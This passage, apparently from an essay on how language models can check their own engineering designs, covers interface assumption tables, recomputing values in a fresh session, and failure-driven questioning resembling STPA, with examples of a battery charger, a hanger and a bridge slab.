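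For engineering work, one could similarly ask the model to recalculate the final safety factor with all the suggested corrections applied at once. Each of the steel hanger's five errors could look minor if the model corrected them one at a time, but correcting all five together would show that the hanger cannot carry its load. Nobody seems to have tested this request, or the next one, on designs with compounding errors.

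The next proposal is to have the model list the assumptions at every interface, as suggested for the fan roof, and add a source for each one. For the battery charger, the list would contain:

| What one side needs | What the other side provides |
|---|---|
| Cell: at most 500 mA (cell datasheet) | Charger: 1,000 mA (calculated from the 1-kilohm resistor) |
| Charger: the cell's temperature (charger datasheet) | Fixed resistor: a constant 25 °C (schematic) |

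Both rows show a mismatch, and a program could find the first by comparing two numbers. The sources matter because a model working from a figure of 500 milliamps may write 500 on both sides. Calculating the value from the resistor on the schematic prevents this. The list can still omit an interface the model missed, such as a sensor shared by two controllers under different names.

A model can also recalculate the important values from the requirements in a fresh session, without seeing its earlier design. A program then compares the new values with those in the design. For the bridge slab, the model would get the new width and the spacing limit and calculate 24 bars, and the program would flag the 22 in the schedule.

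Researchers have tested similar methods. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes a system that generates a program and its tests independently from the same description, then uses their agreement to filter out invalid tests. The researchers also examined 100 invalid tests written by language models and found that 28% required behaviour the description had not requested. Huang and colleagues found that a majority vote among nine separate GPT-3.5 answers got 88.2% of the mathematics problems right, while three copies of the model that critiqued each other over two rounds, also giving nine responses in total, got 83.0%. But recomputing cannot find a load that is missing from the requirements, because both calculations would leave it out.

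The remaining proposal is to start from a failure of the whole design and ask what conditions would cause it. For the charger, the question could be how the cell might exceed 45 °C in a 30 °C room. One answer is that the current is too high and the temperature cut-off does not work. The model then has to check the schematic for both conditions, so it considers the two errors together instead of in separate blocks.

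This resembles the first steps of STPA, but it appears untested as a prompt for self-critique. Some caution is warranted because models often missed rare hazards in studies of AI-written hazard analyses. The question can also produce many false alarms, because every device fails under some conditions. An engineer can limit false alarms by specifying the conditions the design must withstand, such as the hottest room where the charger will be used, and by requiring a calculated temperature for every failure the model lists.
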